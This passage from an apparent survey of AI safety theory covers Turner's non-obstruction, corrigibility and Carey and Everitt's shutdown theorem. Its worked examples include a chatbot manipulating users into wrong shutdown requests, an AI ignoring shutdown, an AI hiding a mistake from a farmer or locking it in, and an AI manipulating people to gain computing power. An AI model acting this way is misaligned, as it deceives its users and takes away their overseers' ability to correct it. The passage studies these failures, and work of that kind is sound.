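Whether a plan passes the average floor also depends on the units designers use for each goal. If they doubled the scale for cooking, the person would lose 1.2 and gain 0.6 under the kitchen plan, so the average floor would forbid it. If they doubled the scale for the archive instead, the plan would pass easily. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that different people's rewards may also have very different scales, and that designers may struggle to find caring coefficients that correct for this. The one-sided penalty has the same weakness. A per-goal floor without a tolerance doesn't, because multiplying both sides of V_g(current) ≥ V_g(baseline) by a positive number never changes whether it holds.

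### Turner's non-obstruction condition

In 2020, Alex Turner proposed a condition for the decision to switch an AI on. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals if switching it on doesn't reduce the person's ability to achieve any of them. In the notation used earlier, this means that

V(g, on, h, r) ≥ V(g, off, h, r) for every goal g in the set

Here "on" means that people have just switched the AI on, and "off" means that they leave it off. The model of how the person would pursue each goal is h, and r is what the AI will actually do. Non-obstruction therefore sets a separate floor for each goal, using a world without the AI as the baseline.

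Turner illustrated the condition with a small game. The person first decides whether to switch the AI on. If they switch it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs themselves, but can't get pancakes.

Suppose the AI always makes the same choice. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties, and the table shows how many of these rankings the AI would obstruct.

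| The AI's choice | People it obstructs | Rankings it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | Those who prefer donuts or dogs to pancakes | 4 of 6 |
| Donuts | Those who prefer dogs to donuts | 3 of 6 |
| Dogs | Those who prefer donuts to dogs | 3 of 6 |

An AI that always makes the same choice obstructs someone, because the outcome no longer depends on what the person wants. Pancakes are the only outcome the person couldn't have reached alone, but an AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs the person under the most preference rankings.

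The AI can avoid this without guessing the person's goal. If the game let the person tell the AI what they wanted, and the AI then provided it, everyone would get their favorite of three outcomes instead of their favorite of two, and the AI would follow the same policy for everybody. Turner argues that an AI can preserve many goals at once by leaving the person some control, because the person's actions already depend on their goal.

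He used the same reasoning to describe manipulation. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones no matter what they wanted beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated them, and it has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had. On this view, designers can forbid harmful manipulation without defining manipulation separately, provided they can predict how people with different preferences would respond to the AI.

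Turner added some practical limits. The condition can allow a very small decrease, and it should cover a reasonable period, such as a year. It should also leave out goals such as "nobody ever activates an AI", which any AI obstructs. Strictly, the condition should hold the whole time the AI is on, not just when people activate it.

The "off" baseline can still give strange results. If another AI would soon kill everyone, an AI that kills everyone first may count as non-obstructive. A friendly AI would count as obstructive if switching it on set off a bomb through an unlikely chain of events. Turner accepted these results because the condition concerns what happens rather than what the AI intends.

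Non-obstruction sets a floor for each goal, which is the same as an average floor that must hold for every possible weighting of the goals. If no ability falls, no weighted average of the abilities can fall, so a non-obstructive AI doesn't reduce a person's power whatever weights designers choose. Conversely, if the average doesn't fall under any weighting, it doesn't fall when one goal has all the weight, so no single ability falls. Designers who can't agree on how much cooking matters compared with an archive could use a per-goal floor without settling the question.

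### Corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction

An AI is *corrigible*, in Turner's sense, if it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He argued that people want corrigibility mainly because it leads to non-obstruction. Designers don't know exactly what people want, so they can't build an AI that pursues exactly that. They need one that leaves people able to pursue many different goals, including ones they adopt later. Letting people correct the AI is one way to achieve this.

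Turner supported the distinction with cases in which an AI has one property without the other. An AI might never resist correction but act too fast for people to correct it in time, so it would be corrigible but could still obstruct them. Another AI might hide, compensate people for the little energy it used, and destroy itself once they had built a friendly AI. It wouldn't obstruct anyone's goals, even though nobody could correct it.

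He also imagined an AI that people can't correct but that makes them much more able to achieve their goals and then lets them decide their own future. He thought it would be odd to call such an AI "incorrigible", because the word is literally true but has the wrong connotations. He still recommended building AIs that people can correct, because it is hard to know in advance that an AI will leave people's abilities intact, and correction helps if that prediction is wrong.

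One commenter worried that if an AI protects people's attainable utility only on the assumption that they act skillfully, people who don't have no guarantee. Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why corrigibility is useful, not as a constraint on an AI searching for the plan with the most reward. He added that people who use an AI poorly won't get good outcomes from a corrigible one either.

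This reply defends the concept, but the objection still applies when designers turn non-obstruction into a per-goal floor, because the AI then has to calculate the person's abilities itself. If its model h overestimates the person's competence, the AI will permit actions that obstruct them, as the robot in the kitchen experiment did when it assumed the person could see into closed cupboards.

### Obedience and vigilance

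Michael Dennis suggested in a comment to Turner that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt (2023) proved a version of this claim in *Human Control* for an AI that a person can ask to shut down.

In their model, the AI first acts. The person then observes part of the situation and may request shutdown. The AI then either shuts down or keeps running, and the result gives the person utility U. In the main example, a chatbot's goal is to keep its user talking. Half of users like the conversation and gain 1 if it continues, while the other half lose 1. Everyone gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The chatbot can manipulate users into requesting the opposite of what they want, and it can obey or ignore their requests.

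Carey and Everitt define two conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person requests shutdown, the AI shuts down with certainty, along with any subagents it has made. This must hold even in situations in which the person wouldn't normally make the request.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever they would expect to do better with the AI off, given what they can observe and what the AI will really do. They may also request it at other times.

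Carey and Everitt consider changes to a person's values and to the behavior that follows from them. They call an AI non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, the person can still expect at least as much utility as they would if the AI shut down. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance, meaning that the person remains vigilant in every situation in which they were vigilant before.

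One half of the proof divides situations into two groups. In the first, the person would expect to be better off if the AI shut down. A vigilant person requests shutdown in these situations, an obedient AI complies, and the person gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, the person expects to do at least as well with the AI running. So, whatever their values, the person does no worse on average than they would with shutdown.

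The other half shows that any exception can harm someone. Suppose that in one case out of a thousand, a person requests shutdown and the AI ignores the request. In the other 999 cases, the person makes no request and gains 1 compared with shutdown. If the person loses more than 999 when ignored, they would have been better off shutting the AI down. Carey and Everitt construct such a person for any AI that sometimes disobeys, and make a similar argument for any AI that doesn't ensure vigilance.

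This half of the theorem requires a very large set of possible values, including some under which a single act of disobedience is a disaster. An AI that is non-obstructive for a short list of goals may still disobey. For example, it could satisfy a floor on a person's ability to cook, reach the workshop, phone a friend and use an archive even if it ignored shutdown requests that didn't affect any of those abilities.

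The chatbot example shows why doing what people want isn't enough. One chatbot manipulates every user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite, so it shuts down for exactly the users who dislike the conversation. The average user gains ½, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot. But if the user's values change so that they care only about whether the chatbot obeys, they lose 1 with the manipulative chatbot and would lose nothing if it shut down. The manipulative chatbot therefore obstructs them.

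### The theorem's limits

The theorem covers only a single request to shut down, although Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer interaction as a series of such requests. It also doesn't cover changes that make a person less vigilant. Someone who likes a chatbot has no reason to monitor it, so they count as vigilant even if they pay no attention. If they later came to dislike it and still paid no attention, they might fail to request shutdown, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

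Another limit is that Carey and Everitt compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has already acted, whereas Turner compares switching it on with leaving it off. Under their comparison, an AI can do damage and then make itself indispensable, so that shutdown would be even worse. They therefore add a condition called *caution*, which requires the person's expected utility after shutdown to be no lower than a neutral level that the designers choose. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that such an AI never leaves the person's expected utility below the neutral level.

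Suppose a person's attainable utility for having a hot dinner is 0.8 without any AI, and this is the neutral level. A robot can break the stove or leave it alone. In either case, it then offers to cook.

| What the robot does | Value if it keeps running | Value if it shuts down | No worse than shutdown | No worse than never switching it on | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the stove and cooks badly | 0.7 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
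| Breaks the stove and cooks well | 0.9 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves the stove alone and cooks well | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner's baseline detects the damage to the stove when the robot cooks badly, but not when it cooks well enough to make up for the damage. Caution detects it in both cases. A per-goal floor would too, if designers calculated attainable utility assuming the robot does nothing after its current action.

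Even a shutdown-instructable AI can combine harm with help, because the conditions measure the person's utility as a single total. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might not request shutdown, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. Similarly, exchanging a kitchen for an archive passes the average floor but not the per-goal floor.

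Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes the AI's task reward subject to the conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. The conditions resemble a floor, because no task reward can justify breaking them. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true utility function, and designers who knew it could build an AI to maximize it directly. Checking obedience doesn't require this, but the AI still has to understand what shutdown means. This is harder for an AI that runs an electricity network, where switching the AI off suddenly could be dangerous, or for one that has passed its work on to other agents.

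Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP and similar methods could encourage caution without knowledge of the person's values, by favoring actions with small or reversible effects. A per-goal floor that assumes an idle robot would serve the same purpose more directly, using a set of auxiliary goals in place of the unknown utility function. The floor wouldn't ensure that the person was vigilant. For that, Carey and Everitt suggest other methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training an AI to explain the consequences of its plans. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

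## Does protecting every goal block changes people would want?

A per-goal floor forbids any action that makes a person less able to achieve even one goal, however much it helps them achieve others. Soon after Turner proposed non-obstruction, Joe Collman objected that such a floor can protect people's mistakes, because it is set at what they would achieve without the AI, and without the AI they may be about to make a mistake.

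### How a floor can protect a mistake

Collman's argument has four steps:

1. People worry about powerful technology because they expect to become very good at pursuing goals and may pursue the wrong one. If they stayed equally poor at everything, there would be much less to worry about.
2. Without the AI, then, people will probably end up very able to achieve a few narrow goals and much less able to achieve the rest. A graph of their attainable utility across goals would have sharp peaks.
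3. Some peaks don't matter here, because they belong to goals outside the auxiliary set, such as filling the world with paperclips. But if a peak belongs to a goal in the set, the AI has to keep the person's ability at least that high.
4. The AI therefore can't lower the peak to raise everything else, even if people would want that on reflection.

In Collman's illustration, people mistakenly remake the world as a utopia for fans of 1980s hairstyles. A non-obstructive AI could improve this world for everyone else, but only in ways that leave the hairstyle fans no worse off.

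He also described how careful people could make such a mistake. They might rule out too many of their possible goals, then cut corners on the ones they had ruled out. Or they might overlook something that matters for almost all the remaining goals but not for one of them.

An invented example shows the second kind of mistake. A farmer plans to dam a stream, and there are ten auxiliary goals. One is just to stop the floods. The other nine also include keeping something that needs running water below the dam, such as trout or a place to swim. The farmer hasn't realized that the dam will dry up the stream every summer, so they would build the same dam for any of the ten goals. If the AI tells them, they won't be sure how much the stream matters to them, so they will build a lower dam that lets some water through.

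| What the AI does | Attainable utility for stopping floods only | Attainable utility for each of the other nine goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.450 |
| Helps build the dam | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.455 |
| Tells the farmer about the stream | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.895 |

The per-goal floor lets the AI help build the dam but not tell the farmer about the stream. Collman wrote such choices as lists of changes in ability, one for each goal. Under the floor, the AI has to prefer (+1, 0, …, 0) to (−1, +10, …, +10). These are the changes in the table, in units of 0.05. He thought giving an AI this preference would probably cause trouble, almost regardless of the baseline.

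Part of the objection holds even without peaks, as when the floor prevented the robot from rearranging the flat. Peaks strengthen the objection, because the floor may then protect an ability that exists only because of a mistake.

A one-sided penalty is more lenient. Telling the farmer causes an average loss of 0.005, so with λ = 2 the penalty is only 0.01. But the AI gets no reward for the nine gains, so it will tell the farmer only if doing so helps with its own task.

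### Withholding information and locking in the mistake

Collman gave a similar example in which people don't know which of two goals they have. Their current plan is excellent for one goal but does only 40 percent as well for the other. The AI knows of a plan that does 99 percent as well for the first goal and much better for the second. They would want to hear about it. But if the AI predicts that they would switch plans, telling them reduces their attainable utility for the first goal by 1 percent, and the floor forbids this.

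The problem arises because people can have a goal without knowing exactly what it is. An ideal planner certain of their goal could ignore any advice that didn't serve it, so telling them more would never make them less able to achieve it. A realistic goal-conditioned human policy has to allow for people who are unsure of their goal and therefore compromise.

The floor can also give an AI a reason to make a mistake permanent. Suppose the AI says nothing about the stream but does the farm chores. This gives the farmer time to walk along the stream, and in August they notice the problem and want to change the plan. If the AI stops them, it obstructs the nine other goals. If it doesn't, their attainable utility for stopping floods ends at 0.85, instead of the 0.90 it would have been if they had never switched the AI on.

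The AI can avoid both violations by finishing the dam in concrete before August, while the farmer still wants it. Switching the AI off would then never have made the farmer better able to achieve any goal. Collman pointed out that the AI would lock in the mistake because it predicted that people would otherwise correct it.

The AI could satisfy the floor by leaving the chores alone. But if its task is to do them, finishing the dam first may be the only permitted way.

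### Turner's replies

Turner agreed that non-obstruction protects whatever peaks exist and that an AI could do better than the condition requires. But he doubted that people's abilities would be so uneven. Each point on Collman's graph describes an imagined case where people try their best to achieve one goal. A world heading for a hairstyle utopia would make the graph uneven only if people would end up there even when they wanted something else. Turner found it strange that people with such different goals would all build the same utopia. He expected them to be better at some things than others, but to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals.

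Collman replied that people with different goals can share a mistake. In the farmer example, all ten calculations, one for each goal, lead to the same dam because the farmer overlooks the same fact each time. Collman thought one mistake was unlikely to affect every goal. He expected many mistakes, each affecting a small group of similar goals and leaving a narrow peak.

Another commenter suggested that people might miss every target by about the same amount, which would leave them about equally able to reach each one. Collman saw no reason to expect mistakes of equal size. Turner's definition can't settle this, because the answer depends on which mistakes people would actually make. Turner said his view didn't depend on the answer.

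Turner also argued that a non-obstructive AI could still be very useful. For example, it could give people a lot of money and then shut itself off, which would help them whether they wanted more or less of something. Collman answered that even this gift requires some competence from its recipients. If a hidden error in their software turns every attempt to reduce a quantity into an attempt to increase it, the money will make people who want less of that quantity worse off. Turner replied that he hadn't meant the gift to work for every imaginable person.

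An AI can also make a forbidden exchange permissible by making up for what the person loses. Suppose the AI tells the farmer about the stream and also supplies a pump that adds 0.07 to their attainable utility for stopping floods, bringing it to 0.92. No ability has then fallen below its baseline. The floor therefore blocks fewer improvements when an AI can offset losses in this way. But the AI has no reason to offer the pump if it can do its task by helping with the original dam.

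Turner also maintained that non-obstruction is a way to understand corrigibility, not a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which help people understand how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. He also thought that nobody could work out the goal-conditioned human policy, which an AI would need to apply the rule.

Collman answered that non-obstruction has to rule out some AIs even when used as a way of thinking, and that it seems to rule out an AI that gives people advice they would want.

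Rohin Shah's reservation was instead that non-obstruction demands too little. If an AI acts slowly enough and lets people correct it, they can keep making it more useful, so it will usually improve their lives, but non-obstruction only requires that it not make them worse off. Shah preferred to describe the aim as keeping people in control of which goals AIs pursue in the future.

### A dilemma about competence

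Designers also have to decide how competent the modeled person should be, and Collman argued that either choice causes trouble.

If the AI's model assumes that people plan well, the AI could build the farmer a dam with a valve that someone has to open every morning to keep the house from flooding. The modeled farmer never forgets, so the AI predicts no loss and the floor permits the dam. The house then floods when the real farmer forgets the valve in the first week. Collman compared this to an AI that leaves people on a knife-edge between two chasms and then blames them for falling.

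If the model instead includes people's mistakes, the baseline includes the results of those mistakes. In the table, for example, the farmer's attainable utility for stopping floods is 0.90 only because the farmer has overlooked the stream. The floor protects that value, so it forbids the AI to point out the mistake.

These problems have different causes. The valve is dangerous because the model is wrong, so a better model would prevent the accident. The second problem would remain even if the model predicted the farmer's behavior perfectly.

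A model that assumes moderate competence has some of both problems. Heitzig and Potham (2025) model a person who sometimes acts from habit and otherwise chooses better actions more often than worse ones. If designers used this model to set a floor, people who blundered more than it predicted would have less protection, and the baseline would still include the predicted blunders.

Heitzig and Potham instead use the model to give an AI reasons to improve people's decisions. The modeled person can be more rational in some situations than in others, so an AI that maximizes human power has an incentive to bring about situations in which people choose well. It also has an incentive to share information. A per-goal floor permits such improvements only if they leave the person at least as able to achieve each goal.

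Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition offers a partial solution because it requires the AI to ensure, not just assume, that the person will request shutdown when necessary. Even someone who knows almost nothing can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. They would then lose the AI's help, but they could request shutdown less often if they knew more about its plans. Carey and Everitt stress that their conditions describe an AI together with a particular person, so an AI that meets them with an attentive user may not meet them with a careless one.

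### Three repairs

Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and Collman agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve, for each goal, at least 98 percent of what people could have achieved without the AI. This would permit the advice that reduces what people can achieve by 1 percent for one of their two possible goals. It would also let people spend a few thousand years thinking about what they want before acting. Collman expected people to lose a lot through such a delay, but less than 2 percent of what they could eventually achieve.

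Lowering the floor to 98 percent of the original value isn't always enough. In the farmer's case, the floor for stopping floods falls from 0.90 to 0.882, but telling the farmer reduces the value to 0.85, a loss of almost 6 percent, so it is still blocked. Collman wanted a way to calculate the margin that a given set of goals needs. He didn't mind whether it was 0.01 or 0.001 percent, but thought that 80 percent would mean something strange was going on.

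A percentage margin also needs a meaningful zero. In the kitchen experiment, a person lost a point for every action. If someone can expect −10 points without the AI, 98 percent of that is −9.8, so a 98 percent floor would require the AI to make them better off. This problem doesn't arise if attainable utility is a probability of success, which can't be negative.

Collman suggested comparing outcomes with a world in which the AI is off but people know everything it knows. Hiding information would then no longer help the AI meet the floor. In the farmer's case, the baseline becomes 0.85 for stopping floods and 0.90 for each of the other goals. Telling the farmer what the AI knows, which was banned before this change, meets the new floor exactly. Helping with the original dam or doing nothing fails it, so the AI must tell the farmer.

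He came to doubt this repair because it assumes unrealistically capable people. If designers give the modeled person the AI's knowledge in both worlds, the AI may take actions, such as installing the valve, that only someone with that knowledge could survive. If only the baseline person gets that knowledge, the floor may be too high. A medical AI, for example, can't teach a patient everything it knows, so it may be unable to make the real patient as capable as the imagined one.

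The third repair is to drop the separate floors and maximize total ability across a well-chosen set of goals. In the farmer example, the total is 8.95 if the AI tells the farmer about the stream and 4.55 if it helps with the original dam, so the AI tells the farmer about the stream. Collman first thought this approach was better than non-obstruction, but later wrote that it missed the point because it looks nothing like corrigibility.

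For example, suppose the AI could build a different dam over the farmer's objections, and this dam gave values of 0.80 for stopping floods and 0.95 for each of the other goals. The total would be 9.35, so an AI that maximized the total would overrule the farmer. A corrigible AI would stop when the farmer told it to.

The result also depends on how designers calculate the total. Heitzig and Potham's power measure favors reliable abilities. Suppose an AI takes 0.05 from one of the farmer's nine weaker goals and adds it to stopping floods. The average stays the same, but the sum of squares rises from 2.25 to 2.305, so this measure rewards the AI for widening the gap between the farmer's strongest ability and the others. Telling the farmer would still score far higher, at 8.01. Between people, by contrast, Heitzig and Potham require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one count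 as an improvement.

### When the AI changes what people want

The farmer learned a fact, but an AI can also change people's goals. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied a condition for this case that resembles a per-goal floor. They call an AI's policy *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, they recommend one that no other such policy could improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another.

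This condition is stricter than non-obstruction. Turner's calculation lets people behave differently for each goal, so an AI can satisfy many goals by following different instructions from different people. Carroll and colleagues instead use every reward function to judge the same policy with the same results.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores further ones at +100. By his original values, the AI should never show him such material, even after he comes to like it, but by his later values, it always should. Doing nothing is the only unambiguously desirable option.

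Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. They found that each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. For example, maximizing reward according to the person's initial values can lock those values in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep him one, and if he changes his mind, it will try to change him back.

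Carroll and colleagues also found that rewards alone don't show whether influence is bad, because the same rewards can, with a different story, describe a change that seems desirable. Designers could make the rule less strict by leaving some of a person's possible values out of the set it protects, but they would have to judge which values deserve protection. This matters for tutoring and therapy systems, whose main purpose may be to change how people think. If no action is unambiguously good, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might reconsider whether to build the system.

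### What "off" means when other AIs exist

The world may be terrible if people leave the AI off, which is an instance of the warning by Lindner and colleagues that inaction baselines aren't always safe. Turner thought a stronger objection than Collman's was the case of a second AI that would destroy the world anyway, but concluded that such a world was a silly baseline to choose.

He gave a less extreme example with AIs that maximize clicks on advertisements. The first makes everyone slightly less able to achieve most goals, and each later one reduces that ability a little more. When a weak but well-meaning AI arrives, it hardly helps anyone, yet it counts as non-obstructive because people were already so limited.

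A margin makes this kind of decline easier to miss. If each new AI has to preserve only 98 percent of what people could achieve just before it arrived, 35 AIs in a row could reduce an ability to 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49 of its original value without any breaking the rule.

Another commenter pointed out that if an AI failed to start, people might reboot it or switch on a very similar one. The world with the AI "off" would then contain almost the same AI, so it would hardly differ from the world with the AI on. Turner answered that designers should imagine what they could achieve on their own over a limited period, such as a month. For the advertising example, he suggested comparing the AI with ordinary conditions, such as those of the early 21st century.

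Collman doubted that anyone could clearly define a world without powerful optimizers. Even without AI, people might enhance and connect their own brains, become very capable, and still pursue a narrow, mistaken goal.

He also described a problem with two AIs. The first is non-obstructive compared with a world that has no powerful optimizers. It lets someone build a second AI that pursues a narrow goal, because the result is still better than that baseline. The second AI then makes sure humans can't reverse its success. If the first AI must also be non-obstructive from that moment on, it isn't allowed to undo this even if it could, because people would be better able to achieve the narrow goal with the first AI off.

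Collman concluded that designers who want people's abilities to stay above some moderate, even level should state that level. With a fixed floor of 0.8 for each of the farmer's goals, the AI is allowed to tell the farmer about the stream but not to help build the original dam. It must also act, because the nine weaker goals start at 0.40, below the floor.

A fixed floor doesn't require a forecast of the world without the AI, but designers have to choose a reasonable level for every goal, and that level may be out of reach. If a disaster would reduce every ability to 0.01 and the AI could raise them only to 0.5, it would break a floor of 0.8 whether it helped or did nothing.

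## Experiments with agents that protect other people's abilities

Experiments have tested much simpler choices than the farmer's dam. Most of the early evidence comes from *Be Considerate*, the source of the bonus that uses the lower of two values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues released a first version in 2021 and published the paper in 2022. All their tests use gridworlds with a few simulated agents.

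In the basic setup, the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the robot has finished. The researchers left out negotiation and teamwork because they thought a real robot couldn't count on people to cooperate consistently.

The robot needs only a list of possible value functions and their probabilities, so it doesn't have to know who the others are or which actions they can take. Each function gives a person's attainable utility for one goal when the robot is idle. The list can describe several people, or one person whose goal is uncertain. But in most of the experiments the robot knew exactly what the next agent would do, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works under uncertainty.

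### Three ways to count other people

As before, the caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the robot's task reward and its final bonus. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three scores for calculating the bonus:

- The *expected* score is the average of the value functions, weighted by probability.
- The *worst-case* score is the lowest value that any function on the list gives.
- The *loss-only* score is an average too, but it caps each value at its level before the robot began. As shown earlier, this works like a one-sided penalty.

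Suppose three children will each want a doll, and each loses 1 point for every step they take to fetch it. The robot can leave the doll where it is or put it in one of two other places.

| Where the doll ends up | Values for the three children | Expected | Worst-case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −6, −6, −2 | −4.67 | −6 | −4.67 |
| Near the first two children | −2, −3, −8 | −4.33 | −8 | −6.67 |
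| In the middle | −5, −5, −5 | −5 | −5 | −5.67 |

The expected score is highest when the doll is near the first two children, and the worst-case score is highest when it is in the middle. The loss-only score is highest when the doll stays where it is, because this score includes the third child's longer walk but not the shorter walks of the other two.

In the researchers' doll experiment, six agents each entered the grid at a different point, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. The robot left the doll close to most of the agents when it used the expected score, and made the longest walk as short as possible when it used the worst-case score. It left the doll in place only with the loss-only score, for the sake of agent 6. A robot that considered only its own future use of the doll left the doll at its own entrance, and a robot with just the task reward took the doll away.

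The protection for agent 6 depends on α₂. The robot gives each of the six value functions equal weight, so with α₂ = 10, one extra step for one agent reduces the robot's reward by 10/6 ≈ 1.67, while an extra step of its own reduces it by 1. Ignoring discounting, a robot with α₂ below 6 would make another agent walk an extra step to save itself one.

### Whose abilities the robot preserves

The kitchen experiments compare measuring the robot's abilities with measuring the next agent's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues adapted a 2020 method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an AI for staying able to complete tasks that it might receive later. The adapted version measures how well the robot itself could do the next agent's task. Both versions here use the expected score and set both coefficients to 1.

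There are four scenarios:

- Salad: unless the robot closes the fridge, the remaining ingredients spoil.
- Peanut: the robot's cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for the robot, but the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two.
- Salt: the next agent needs the salt shaker back on a shelf. The robot is tall and can use the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to get it.
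- Cookies: the next agent will need a hot oven, which takes two steps to prepare.

In each cell below, the first entry is the number of extra steps the robot takes, and the second is the number the next agent takes. "Blocked" means that the next agent can't finish its task.

| What the robot considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its task | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, 0 |
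| Its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, blocked | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the two agents have the same abilities, so it makes no difference whose abilities the robot measures. In Peanut, the AI-measured reward leads the robot to clean the kitchen only well enough for its own use, and the next agent still can't cook. The robot could have prevented this with one more step. Rohin Shah had asked why preserving an AI's abilities should protect a human's, and Peanut is a case where it doesn't.

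The researchers designed Peanut and Salt to have this feature, so the table doesn't indicate how often the two measures would disagree in practice. The comparison also uses a simplified version of Krakovna's 2020 method that leaves out the reference state against which the full version compares the robot's abilities.

In Cookies, both robots turn on the oven for the next agent. This takes a robot one extra step and saves the next agent two. The expected score rewards this help. A loss-only score would give the robot no reason to take the extra step, and a symmetric score would penalize it for the two steps saved. The kitchen experiments used only the expected score, so they are evidence about whose abilities to measure, but not about whether to penalize gains.

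### How much weight other people get

Another experiment replaces value functions with *options*, which are skills that an agent can use only from certain starting states. Five agents may later want to collect a package from a locked mail room. The robot uses the only key first and then must leave it in one of three places. The robot's bonus is α₂ times the share of agents who can get the key.

| α₂ | Where the robot leaves the key | Agents who can get it |
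|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | The common area, far away | 100% |

Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 gives another 40 percent of the agents access to it, which is worth 0.4 steps to the robot at α₂ = 1 and 2 steps at α₂ = 5. Including the last agent is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 step at α₂ = 5, which is too little to justify the longer walk. Using an average can therefore lead the robot to leave out a minority whose needs are inconvenient. A separate floor for each agent would prevent this, provided that everyone could get the key at the start.

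The robot can also have a different coefficient for each agent. In one gridworld, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The robot, which gives agent 3 the same weight as itself, crosses the garden if its coefficient for agent 2 is 0 and walks around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the robot gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the long way. Agent 3's walk through the garden would count as a loss of 10 × 20 = 200 points, so the robot does better by building the fence. Under the loss-only score, it would not. Agent 3 would have crossed the garden without the robot, so agent 2's starting value already includes that damage, while agent 3's detour is a new loss.

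The largest of these gridworlds, Craft-World, has a toolshed, a materials shop and a factory that needs a key. The robot and then a second agent each have to make a box. If the robot considers only itself, it leaves with the key and the second agent can't make anything. With a small α₂, the robot returns the key on its way out, which reduces its own reward little or not at all. With a large α₂, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues deducted 12 points from the robot's reward for this, and the second agent gained less than the robot lost, so their average reward fell.

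This result follows from the formula, because with both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the robot maximizes the sum of the two agents' rewards, and no other setting can produce a higher sum. If the coefficient on the other agent's reward is above 1, the robot values a step saved for that agent more than a step of its own. Under the loss-only score, the robot would have no reason to carry extra wood, since that only helps the other agent do better than before.

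The 2021 version of the work also includes a test in which both agents act at the same time. In this test, the robot receives a share of the other agent's actual reward instead of a bonus at the end.

| α₂ | Robot's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The robot loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 ≈ 0.011 is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the robot also waits and lets the other agent use the key first, which moves 8 points from the robot to the other agent without changing the total. Designers would hardly need to tune the coefficient in a case like this, because a tiny effort prevents a very large loss.

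### What the gridworlds leave out

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list several limitations. One is that people don't usually wait for a robot to finish before they act, though they nearly do when a household robot works while they are out. Another, discussed earlier, is that the bonus can discourage the robot from finishing.

A more basic gap is that they supplied the value functions themselves and didn't address how a robot would get realistic ones, though they suggest that it could observe people or that designers could use simulations or crowdsourcing. If the value functions are wrong, a robot that appears considerate may do harm. Designers could also misuse the method by choosing coefficients that make the robot reduce someone's abilities.

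The loss-only score also has a loophole, which the researchers point out: the robot may still cause harm and do "just enough good" to make up for it. Help can hide harm when a value function gives only a single total, as in the earlier broken stove example. Designers can narrow the loophole by using separate value functions for cooking and for having dinner.

### Preserving goals and plans

In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, applied the same idea to symbolic planning. In this branch of AI, a program describes the world as a list of facts and searches for actions that make certain facts true. The researchers distinguish three classes of side effect:

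- A *fluent side effect* is any change of fact that the robot's goal didn't call for. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have achieved a goal before the robot acted but can't achieve it afterward by any sequence of actions.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when the way another agent was going to achieve a goal no longer works.

The definition of goal side effects treats the other agent as an ideal planner who will find another way if there is one. The definition of policy side effects uses a particular model of what that agent will do, such as the goal-conditioned human policy h.

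In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean as many as three squares, and a more careful plan leaves the tree and the fountain within reach. The wood is still blocked and the raccoon has to change its route, so this plan has one goal side effect, for the wood, and two policy side effects.

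Each plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. This is a one-sided penalty in which every ability is either 0 or 1 and gains don't count. To find the plan with the lowest score, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem for an ordinary planner that looks for the cheapest plan. For goal side effects, the rewritten problem works as follows:

1. The planner finds actions with which the robot achieves its own goal.
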